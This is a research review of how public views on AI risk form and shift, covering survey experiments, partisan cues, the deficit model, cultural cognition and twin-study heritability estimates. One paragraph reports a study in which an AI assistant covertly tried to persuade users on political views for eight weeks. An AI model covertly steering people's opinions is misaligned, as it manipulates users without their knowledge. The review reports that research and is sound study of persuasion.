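In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people directly for a probability of catastrophe, which few studies have done. They surveyed the audience before and after a one-hour event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions.

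Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same one. Random choices would have produced only about 13 matches, though many people would remember their first answer after an hour.

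| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates more, probably because they were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. The groups began with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain the gap. The row for experts is nearly worthless because it rests on two people changing their answers.

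We can learn very little about the public from this study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. Only half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys. There was no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering twice or from social pressure in the room. One of the two researchers also gave the talk. The audience was not surveyed again a month later, so we don't know whether the rise lasted that long.

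People who know the subject well may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

The choice of argument also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Engagious found that the argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. The argument that AI is dehumanising did much better.

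Neither Hou and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares checked whether the changes lasted. An experiment on political views gives reason for caution about how much such changes matter outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against people's position moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an AI assistant had about a tenth of that effect. People in the open conversation were paying attention to an argument and answered right afterwards, whereas most people meet arguments about AI risk while doing something else.

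### Deliberation

Deliberative polls try to find out what people would think if they had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a representative group, let the members discuss balanced materials and question experts, then survey them again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* did this in October 2025 with 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado. It also used control groups, which make it a much better design than the Harvard event. But participants discussed Colorado's rules for algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so the results are more relevant to everyday regulation than to catastrophe.

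Deliberation can also show whether people change their opinions in response to reasons. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 people discussed 65 policies with chatbots, and their views tended to move in the same direction as those of people in earlier deliberative polls. Guessing or a wish to please would not explain why two such different settings produced similar changes. However, the chatbots might share a slant with the polls' briefing materials, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

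### Launches and warnings

Big events are harder to study because everyone lives through them at once, so there is no control group. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and in May 2023 senior AI figures signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Either could have caused the increase. The warnings may be the more likely cause because the question is about survival, but people who had just tried a chatbot may have been readier to believe them.

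*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that attention to AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release while overall sentiment hardly changed. But Pew's surveys found that concern rose 14 points over roughly the same months. People who post about AI aren't typical of the public, and many who became uneasy may never have posted.

Views changed more slowly after the jump in 2023. Rethink Priorities estimates a 59% chance that a random American from early 2025 would be more worried about AI than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The chance was 51% when the comparison was with mid-2024. Opposition to local data centers rose faster in 2026 than worry about AI had, perhaps because people can react more easily to a nearby building site than to a new model.

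### Moving without tossing coins

These results limit how many people could be answering purely at random. People who answer at random split evenly between two options, so they can make up at most twice the share who chose the less popular one. When 78% choose mandatory standards and 8% choose no regulation, at most 16% of the sample can be answering at random. For a pause, with 57% in favour and 22% against, the limit is 44%. For coordinating with other countries, it is about 80% of Democrats and Republicans, even after accounting for the split between the parties.

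People without a prior view can also work out an answer on the spot, for example by reading that standards would prevent bioweapons and deciding that sounds sensible. Wording experiments can't distinguish these people from those who have wanted standards for years. Both are possible in Zaller's model, where people answer from whatever comes to mind, including what the pollster has just mentioned.

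A 14-point shift after one mention of China suggests that many views about the speed of AI development are weakly held. Views on whether AI needs rules seem much more settled, because majorities still supported rules after hearing counterarguments, when forced to choose, and when America might lose its lead. Good arguments also change weakly held views more easily, as they did for the newcomers at Harvard, and nothing in these experiments suggests that only graduates respond to good arguments.

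## How people judge a technology they know little about

People who know almost nothing about a technology can still give an answer that isn't random, because they judge it by something they know better. Someone who trusts food regulators may assume that any food on sale is safe, and someone who dislikes big companies may distrust whatever they invent. Others go by whether the technology gives them a good or bad feeling, how it worked when they tried it, or where their party stands. Psychologists call these shortcuts heuristics.

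An opinion formed this way isn't random, because the person would probably use the same shortcut next time and reach the same answer. But they may have thought very little about the technology itself.

If people are only guessing, their answers should be unrelated to anything else about them, whereas answers based on mental shortcuts are related to other things about the person. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of about 1,500 Americans on nanotechnology, which means making things on the scale of atoms and molecules. Of those surveyed, 53% had heard nothing about it and another 28% had heard just a little. After reading a two-sentence description, 89% of the sample said whether its benefits or its risks were greater.

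Among people who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, 47% said the benefits were greater, 40% said the risks were, and the rest were unsure. At least some of these people must have been going by something other than chance, even though the split was close to even. On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), men averaged 2.81 and women 2.50. Men were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, and people who had heard of it were more positive, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

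### Whether ignorance causes fear

One common view is that people fear new technologies because they don't understand them. Researchers call this the deficit model, because it explains public opposition by a deficit of knowledge. If it is right, teaching people more science should make them more favourable to new technologies.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included short quizzes on statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made", and questions about people's attitudes to science. The researchers analysed the raw data instead of published results, which avoids the effect of journals' preference for striking findings, and adjusted for age, gender and education.

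People who knew more science were slightly more positive about the technology. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz, which usually means better than about 84% of people, was on average 0.08 standard deviations more positive. The link between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole was stronger, at 0.14, but it still accounts for only about 2% of the variance in those attitudes.

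For particular technologies, the kind of knowledge mattered. General science knowledge had almost no relation to views on genetically modified (GM) food. Knowledge of biology and genetics, which is more relevant to GM food, was linked to more favourable views, but the link was still very small, at about 0.07. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* later used a 2018 survey that also covered poorer countries, and again found that people who knew more were more positive.

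Knowledge may affect how consistent people's opinions are more than whether those opinions are favourable. Allum and colleagues describe British research in which better-informed people had more consistent attitudes to science, and other research in which they held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Freeder and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics, where people who knew which positions go together had more stable views on both sides.

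Opposition to GM food fits the deficit model better. In 2019, the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported a survey in which 501 Americans rated how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it. They then judged whether 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it.

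These links were modest. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.21 between opposition and quiz scores, and 0.29 between opposition and self-rated understanding, so plenty of strong opponents must have known a fair amount of science. The results were similar when the researchers reversed the order of the questions and when they asked about gene therapy. In France and Germany, strong opponents again rated their understanding more highly, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance.

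Climate change differed in that people who rejected the scientific consensus didn't score clearly lower on the quiz, but they were much more likely to be conservative. Fernbach and colleagues suspect that once an issue becomes political, loyalty to a side outweighs the effect of knowledge.

Showing people the gaps in their understanding may not make them less extreme. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that it did so for political views, but *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) failed to replicate the effect.

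A link between knowledge and approval also doesn't mean that knowledge causes approval. In the nanotechnology survey, 81% of people who had heard at least some about the subject thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But Kahan and colleagues noticed that these people were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology can't have made them less worried about mad cow disease, so people who worry less about risks in general were probably also more likely to read about new technology.

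Views of AI don't fit the deficit model well either. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more concerned about certain risks. In America, concern has grown fastest among young adults, who use AI more than older people do.

### Values and balanced information

Kahan and colleagues proposed that people judge risks according to their values, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who admires free enterprise finds it uncomfortable to believe that industry is poisoning people and so tends to dismiss the danger, while someone who resents big business finds the same danger easy to believe.

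The researchers measured values on two scales. One runs from individualist (people should look after themselves and the government should leave markets alone) to communitarian (society should look after everyone). The other runs from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank and authority) to egalitarian. Their theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will see the least danger in new technologies and egalitarian communitarians the most.

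The experiment used 1,862 Americans from a large survey panel. About 1,500 read only the short description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe in. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits. Separate groups were a sensible choice because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer to seem open-minded.

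| Group | Description only | Balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Higher scores mean people saw more benefit. The information did not change the average score, but it moved individualists and communitarians in opposite directions.

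People's values were almost unrelated to their answers until they had read the two paragraphs. This is close to the expression reading of the claim, in which people have leanings all along but need to learn something before their opinions reflect them. Republicans and Democrats who read only the description also had the same average answer, 2.66.

The effect was small, however. After reading the information, the two groups predicted to differ most were 0.24 points apart on a four-point scale. The information group had about 350 people, so each of the four types had only around 90 members on average. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make a difference in the predicted direction more likely to count as statistically significant. The experiment later appeared in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

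In a follow-up, *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that the effect of an argument about nanotechnology depended on the values people thought its author held. This may matter more outside the laboratory, where people rarely read two neutral paragraphs and usually know who is making the argument.

Later experiments give less reason to think that balanced information divides people. In *Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021), 354 Americans read eight short texts on nanotechnology, half about benefits and half about risks. Only about 9% came away with a more extreme version of their original view. For climate change, where people began with stronger opinions, the figure was 12%. On both subjects, the average view moved towards the middle.

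The study by Said and colleagues suggests that reading mixed evidence rarely makes a person's existing view more extreme. It doesn't directly test Kahan's theory, because the researchers didn't sort people by their values. The views of communitarians and individualists could move apart even if few individuals became more extreme.

Bašnáková, Valuš and Masaryk (2023), in *How Risky is Helping Refugees?*, came closer to repeating the original design. They surveyed 1,004 Slovaks in November 2015 and gave about half of them balanced arguments about accepting refugees and about compulsory childhood vaccination. The arguments did not change how risky people thought either was, and the averages in the two groups were identical to two decimal places. Values still predicted people's views. For example, those who wanted to preserve traditional roles saw more danger in helping refugees.

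Slovaks had already heard a lot about refugees by then, so two columns of arguments probably contained little that was new to them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar technologies. The answers to Kahan's questions about values also didn't fall along the same two scales in Slovakia as in the United States, which is a problem for the theory's measurements. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review, reports a related criticism, that the theory conflates culture with values and political ideology.

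Researchers have also long disputed whether telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change affects their views. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2015 that it changed people's beliefs and, through them, their support for action. Kahan reanalysed the data and found that people who saw the message ended up with much the same beliefs and support for action as people who didn't. Defenders of such messages reply that there is little evidence of the polarisation Kahan's theory predicts. Both criticisms could be right if a short message neither persuades people much nor polarises them.

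The evidence that values go with views on risk is much stronger than the evidence that balanced information pushes people with different values apart.

### Trust and personal experience

Few people can check whether an AI system is safe, so many have to rely on those responsible for checking. Dreksler and colleagues found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern AI, and trust in governments was often not high either. Pew Research Center (2025) found in a March 2025 survey that 44% of Americans trusted the US at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust in it to do so.

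In a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in six European countries, Koivula and colleagues found that people with more political trust had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. Trust in the EU was an especially strong predictor. The researchers see this as a sign that people use trust as a shortcut when they evaluate technology.

The method separates lasting differences between people from changes in the same person over time. The strong result was for lasting differences, so it is better evidence that trusting people tend to like AI than that becoming more trusting would improve someone's opinion of it. A generally hopeful person might trust the EU and expect good things from AI without one causing the other. But if people use trust as a shortcut for judging AI, these lasting differences in trust would help explain why their general views of AI are fairly steady even when they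 know little about it.

People who use AI have more direct evidence about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. For its impact on education, the figures were 44% and 14%.

Yet heavy users were about as worried as non-users on some subjects. Among heavy users, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy and 57% expected it to be bad for jobs, compared with 68% and 58% of non-users. If people judged AI purely by whether they felt good about it, heavy users should have been less worried on every subject. People can learn from using a chatbot that it helps with homework, but they learn very little about what happens to their data or to other people's jobs.

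Non-users were also more often unsure, which lowers both their positive and negative figures. Some of the difference must come from people who never tried AI because they already disliked it.

### Party differences

In the United States, Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. These percentages are from the Annenberg surveys, all from the summer of 2026 except the last row, which is from the spring.

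| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| AI will be bad for medical research | 17 | 13 | 4 |

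The gaps are widest on regulation and the environment, which divided the parties long before pollsters asked about AI. A Democrat who had never heard a politician mention AI could reach these answers from their existing views on business and pollution. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a similar finding, that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides.

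The 22-point gap on regulation may also partly reflect views of the president. Saying that the government has done "too little" means criticising the Trump administration, which Democrats are readier to do. A 2025 poll avoided this by asking whether the government *should* strictly regulate AI. 58% of Americans agreed, with little difference between the parties, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In the same poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

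According to Pew Research Center, Democrats and Republicans have also reversed positions on the government's ability to regulate AI, with Democrats now more sceptical than Republicans. The change of president is the obvious explanation, since the technical difficulty of regulating AI is the same for everyone.

Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that this had been true since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The parties now differ more in their views of AI companies. They saw these companies in roughly the same way in 2024, according to an Axios Harris poll described by The Washington Times (2026). Two years later, Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans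 had become more positive.

Similar divisions exist in Europe. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found in a 2023 German survey that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) looked at four ways of moderating what AI systems produce, for example to make them safer or less biased. Supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more likely than others to favour all four. The study attributes this partly to cues from party leaders, but people who join the Greens may already hold values that lead them to favour moderation.

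### Party cues

The timing of the American changes suggests that party cues matter. After Trump returned to office in 2025 and promoted AI and deregulation, Democrats turned against AI companies, while Republicans came to view them more favorably. Before that, voters had few party cues to follow. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of laws in three states. It concludes that early AI laws won support from both parties partly because neither had established a position.

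*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local officials were less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023, but by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported it too.

An experiment could show whether voters are following their leaders or reacting to the same events on their own. Researchers would describe an AI policy to all participants but tell only a random half that Trump supports it. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023) reports this kind of test on other issues, in which people moved towards the positions they heard Trump held. Republicans were less willing to follow Trump to a liberal position if they considered the issue personally important.

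These findings imply that party cues should work well in shaping views on AI, because AI isn't central to most people's lives and light regulation is a conservative position that Republicans would find easy to adopt. But this is a guess, since experiments that attach a party label to an AI policy are hard to find.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested voters' agreement with quotations from public figures. Among American voters, 60% agreed with a statement by Pope Leo that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against ordinary workers. Voters agreed least with the investor Marc Andreessen. Each speaker said something different, so the results can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

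Republican voters haven't simply adopted the administration's position. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but were still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer. That rise could be chance, but it doesn't suggest a move towards deregulation.

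One reason may be that Republicans hear conflicting cues. The White House praises AI, while Hawley calls it a tool of a rich elite. In Zaller's model, a Republican who hears both messages has no partisan reason to reject either, so they may keep both and answer according to whichever comes to mind. For Democrats, distrust of Trump and distrust of large companies lead to the same answer.

### Whether early opinions last

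Early support for nuclear power did not last. In the mid-1970s, clear majorities of Americans supported building more nuclear plants. Opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by the late 1980s, after the Chernobyl disaster, most Americans opposed new plants.

Opinion has kept changing since. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. There was no American accident to explain the fall, and Gallup suggested that cheap energy had more to do with it than fear. Changes in people's knowledge of physics probably don't explain the fall and recovery either.

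Opinion about GM food has also shifted, but it has stayed wary. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, more than two decades after GM food first went on sale. It never became a party issue the way climate change did. Fernbach and colleagues found that over 90% of their American sample opposed it at least somewhat, with no clear difference between liberals, moderates and conservatives. A technology can evidently stay unpopular for a long time without party leaders telling people to dislike it.

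Kahan and colleagues warned in 2008 that nanotechnology could "go the route of nuclear power" and become a focus of cultural conflict. More than a decade later, Said and colleagues still used it as their example of a less contested subject. Most people probably never heard enough about nanotechnology for their values to shape their views of it.

This is a wider problem for the theory. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016) concedes that feelings and cultural values together can't explain why so few risks become controversial. It proposes that a risk divides people when messages about it also insult or threaten one side's way of life. For example, an argument about whether only greedy people would sell a chemical is much harder to ignore than one about whether the chemical is safe to breathe, which can stay technical.

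AI resembles nuclear power more than nanotechnology, because most people have heard of it, politicians argue about it and its data centers face local opposition. If the comparison holds, public opinion could still change a lot, and accidents and prices may change it as much as arguments do.

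## How twin studies estimate the heritability of attitudes

Nuclear power is also one of the few technologies on which researchers have compared the opinions of twins. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) estimated that about a quarter of the variation in Americans' answers about nuclear power was associated with genetic differences. They used a 1980s survey of thousands of twins, some found through Virginia's birth records and others through AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The twins read 28 short phrases from the Wilson–Patterson index, a measure of conservatism, such as "death penalty" and "nuclear power", and answered that they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

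### From two correlations to three shares

Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and share essentially all their genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together in the same home. If identical twins have more similar opinions than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason, unless identical twins also have more similar experiences that shape their opinions.

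The method divides the variance in people's answers into three shares: heritability, shared environment and unshared environment. Identical twins have both their genes and their shared environment in common, so the correlation between their answers (rMZ, for "monozygotic") should equal heritability plus shared environment. For fraternal twins, the correlation (rDZ, for "dizygotic") should equal *half* of heritability plus shared environment. The gap between the two correlations is therefore half of heritability, which gives three formulas:

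- heritability = 2 × (rMZ − rDZ)
- shared environment = 2 × rDZ − rMZ
- unshared environment = 1 − rMZ

For nuclear power, the correlation was 0.42 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins.

- heritability = 2 × (0.42 − 0.29) = 0.26
- shared environment = 2 × 0.29 − 0.42 = 0.16
- unshared environment = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

So about 26% of the variance was associated with genes, 16% with whatever made twins raised together more alike, and 58% with everything else.

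The first figure is less precise than it looks, because doubling the gap between two correlations also doubles the error in it. The approximate standard error of heritability is:

2 × √(SE²MZ + SE²DZ), where each SE = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

Here n is the number of twin pairs. Alford and colleagues had 2,646 identical pairs and 1,744 fraternal pairs, which gives standard errors of 0.016 and 0.022 for the two correlations and 0.054 for heritability. The heritability of views on nuclear power could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because people had only three answers to choose from and the researchers had to estimate how similar the underlying attitudes were.

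With only 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error would be about 17 percentage points, and a heritability of 26% could not be distinguished from zero. Even in a survey as large as this one, the heritabilities of two phrases have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Why "unshared" doesn't mean random

The unshared 58% includes everything that makes identical twins answer differently, so it is not the same as the share of opinion that is random. One twin might have worked at a power station or married an environmental campaigner, or might have misread the question or guessed.

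Measurement error makes twins' attitudes look less alike than they are. Suppose the reliability of the nuclear power question was 0.60, so 40% of the variance in answers was error. Dividing both correlations by 0.60 corrects for this and raises them to 0.70 and 0.48, and the formulas then give quite different shares.

| Source of differences | Share of variance in answers | Share of variance in attitudes, if reliability is 0.60 |
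|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 43% |
| Shared environment | 16% | 27% |
| Unshared environment | 58% | 30% |

In this example, 40 of the original 58 percentage points were error, and the other 18 were lasting differences between twins that came from their separate lives. Those 18 points are 30% of the variance that remains after the error is removed.

A reliability of 0.60 is a reasonable assumption. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010), used the same survey, in which nearly 4,000 twins aged 50 and over were asked the questions again about two years later. On nuclear power, they attributed 45% of the variance among men and 42% among women to error, which implies reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.58. Some of that "error" must have come from people who really changed their minds in those two years, so the true reliability was probably a little higher. Answers about school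 prayer were much steadier, with only 14% error.

Like the three-wave formula, the correction can't distinguish a vague question from a person who guesses. But the correlation between twins does limit how many people could be guessing. If guessers' answers are as spread out as everyone else's, a correlation of 0.42 is possible only if neither twin was guessing in at least 42% of identical pairs. If guessers are scattered at random among the pairs, at most 35% of people were guessing, since 65% × 65% is about 42%. If either both twins in a pair guess or neither does, the limit is 58%.

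Both limits assume that identical twins with real opinions always agree, which is very unlikely, so the true share of guessers was probably well below either limit. For school prayer, where identical twins correlated at 0.66, the limits are 19% and 34%.

### What else the American twins showed

Answers to all 28 phrases were partly heritable, from 18% for "liberals" to 41% for "school prayer". The researchers also combined the answers into a conservatism index and looked at several other measures from the same survey. The shares below come from unrounded correlations, so some differ slightly from what the formulas give with rounded ones.

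| Measure | rMZ | rDZ | Heritability | Shared environment | Unshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 28 phrases | 0.47 | 0.31 | 32% | 16% | 53% |
| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| Feelings about the two parties | 0.48 | 0.32 | 31% | 17% | 52% |
| Readiness to give an opinion | 0.39 | 0.20 | 36% | 2% | 61% |
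| Level of education | 0.86 | 0.66 | 40% | 46% | 14% |

The index is more heritable than any single phrase, mainly because errors in the 28 answers partly cancel out. It also measures something broader, general conservatism, which could be 43% heritable even if views on each policy are less so.

Party affiliation has the lowest heritability in the table, although it was the most stable political answer in Converse's panel. People seem to get their party largely from their family and then keep it. Alford and colleagues had expected this because religion is similar. Children of Methodists tend to be Methodists because their parents raised them that way, while how religious a person is depends more on genes.

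To measure readiness to give an opinion, the researchers counted how many of the 28 phrases each person agreed or disagreed with instead of ticking "uncertain". The median was 21. Genes influenced this number, but upbringing seemed to make almost no difference. People's tendency to say that they have no opinion is therefore partly heritable, which complicates the claim that opinions are either heritable or random. That tendency may reflect a habit of answering cautiously more than a lack of views.

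The claim also makes the highly educated an exception to inheritance, even though educational attainment is about as heritable as conservatism. That similarity doesn't show whether education makes people's opinions more or less heritable. Testing that requires comparing twins with different amounts of education or knowledge.

### Computer music, fluoridation and other countries

Few twin studies have asked about technology. One exception is a 1986 study of Australian adults by the geneticist Nick Martin and colleagues, which used 50 Wilson–Patterson phrases, including "computer music" and "fluoridation" (adding fluoride to drinking water). *Genes, Culture and Personality* (Eaves, Eysenck and Martin, 1989) gives the results for each phrase.

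The estimated heritability of views on computer music was 26%, with the other 74% of the variation coming from unshared environment, including error. For fluoridation, estimated heritability was 46%. The best-fitting model for both phrases included no effect of shared environment. Upbringing may still have had a small effect. The researchers left shared environment out whenever the model explained the data well enough without it, and any small effect would then have been counted as genetic.

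Computer music is probably the closest topic to AI in these studies. The twins answered in the early 1980s, when most of them can't have heard much of it, and 24% of men and 32% of women said they were uncertain. Guessing could therefore explain why twins didn't share much of the variation in answers. But pure guessing would have produced a correlation of about zero between identical twins, and theirs was higher, so something they had in common must have affected their answers.

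Views on both technologies were also almost unrelated to general conservatism. Any inherited leaning for or against a new technology may therefore have little to do with whether someone is on the left or right. But Eaves and colleagues warn against reading too much into single phrases.

A comparison between countries supports that warning. Alford and colleagues matched 12 American phrases with the same or similar ones from the Australian study. The average heritability was 32% in the United States and 31% in Australia, but the heritabilities of individual phrases were almost uncorrelated between the two countries (about 0.07). Views on immigration were 32% heritable in the United States, while views on "nonwhite immigration" were 7% heritable in Australia. Views on the death penalty were 31% heritable in the United States and 48% in Australia.

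So the average is fairly reliable, but the figure for any one phrase is not. The 26% for nuclear power is weak evidence of how heritable views on nuclear power are elsewhere, and even weaker evidence of how heritable views on AI are.

In the Australian data, shared environment mattered most for the phrases most closely linked to conservatism, such as "Bible truth" and "nudist camps", whereas heritability was unrelated to the strength of that link. This suggests that people may learn at home which conservative opinions go together. Eaves and colleagues were cautious about this too, because similarity between spouses can make genetic effects look like effects of upbringing.

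The largest collection of evidence is *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (Hatemi, Medland and colleagues, 2014), which combined nine studies of more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies over four decades. ScienceNordic lists the countries as Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) report the combined result as 40% genetic, 18% shared environment and 42% unshared environment. These shares are close to those for the American conservatism index. They describe broad political outlooks, but answers to single questions are usually less heritable.

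### Whether identical twins are treated more alike

Critics have objected most to the assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments. Identical twins are more likely to share a bedroom and have the same friends. If this makes their political opinions more alike, the formulas count the effect as genetic.

A small difference in treatment would change the heritability estimate a lot. If being treated more alike raised the correlation between identical twins' views on nuclear power from 0.37 to 0.42, the true heritability would be 16% instead of the estimated 26%. Each hundredth added to the correlation adds two percentage points to the estimate.

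Researchers have tested in several ways whether similar treatment leads to similar politics. One test relies on the fact that some parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have. If similar treatment explained why identical twins have more similar politics, fraternal twins whose parents believed they were identical should resemble each other as much as identical twins do. According to Alford and colleagues, they don't. Martin's team also found that twins who saw more of each other were no more alike in their conservatism.

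Twins raised apart provide a stronger test because the same parents can't have treated them alike. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that a study of such twins in Minnesota put the heritability of conservatism at 56%, though this figure is imprecise because twins raised apart are rare. The article also describes research on people aged about 9 to 75 that found signs of genetic influence on conservatism only after age 20.

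The finding about age is harder for critics to explain. If childhood treatment made identical twins more alike, the effect should be strongest while they live at home. Hatemi and colleagues describe a study that followed adolescent twins and found that identical pairs were more alike in their politics than fraternal pairs only after they had left home. It is still possible that identical twins influence each other more as adults, but the evidence on contact between twins gives little support for this.

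Hatemi and colleagues also tested the assumption by adding twins' parents and ordinary siblings to the analysis. Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than ordinary siblings, so if their opinions are more similar, something about growing up as twins must be responsible. They ran 56 tests, separately for men and women, and found a clear effect of this kind in only six, when chance alone would produce about three.

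One of the six was women's views on nuclear power. The correlation was 0.26 for fraternal twin sisters but 0.12 for ordinary sisters. Twins reach adulthood at the same time and hear the same news at the same age, which might matter more for nuclear power than for older issues. Men did not show the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.20 for fraternal twin brothers and 0.26 for ordinary brothers.

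The model also estimated the heritability of attitudes to nuclear power at 48% for men and 13% for women. When calculated with the simple formulas, the gap is about three times its standard error. A gap that large could still occur by chance on one of the 28 phrases, but it is another reason not to rely on the single figure of 26%.

This test can show whether being a twin matters, but it only indirectly addresses the possibility that parents might treat identical twins in a special way that they don't treat fraternal ones. Hatemi and colleagues think their results would have revealed the effect of such treatment. They could probably have missed a modest effect, though, because several of their estimates put the twin environment at around 10% of the variance but were not statistically significant.

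Identical twins were not much more alike than fraternal twins in their choice of party, but they should have been if special treatment made them agree about everything. Special treatment probably makes some estimates of heritability too high, but it would be difficult to explain all of them this way.

### Couples who think alike

Similarity between spouses creates an error in the opposite direction. The formulas assume that fraternal twins share half of the genes that affect an opinion, which is true only if their parents are no more alike in those genes than two strangers. If people with an inherited leaning towards conservatism tend to marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of those genes and resemble each other more in their opinions. Identical twins already share all their genes, so the gap between the two correlations shrinks. As a result, the formulas underestimate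 heritability and overestimate the effect of upbringing.

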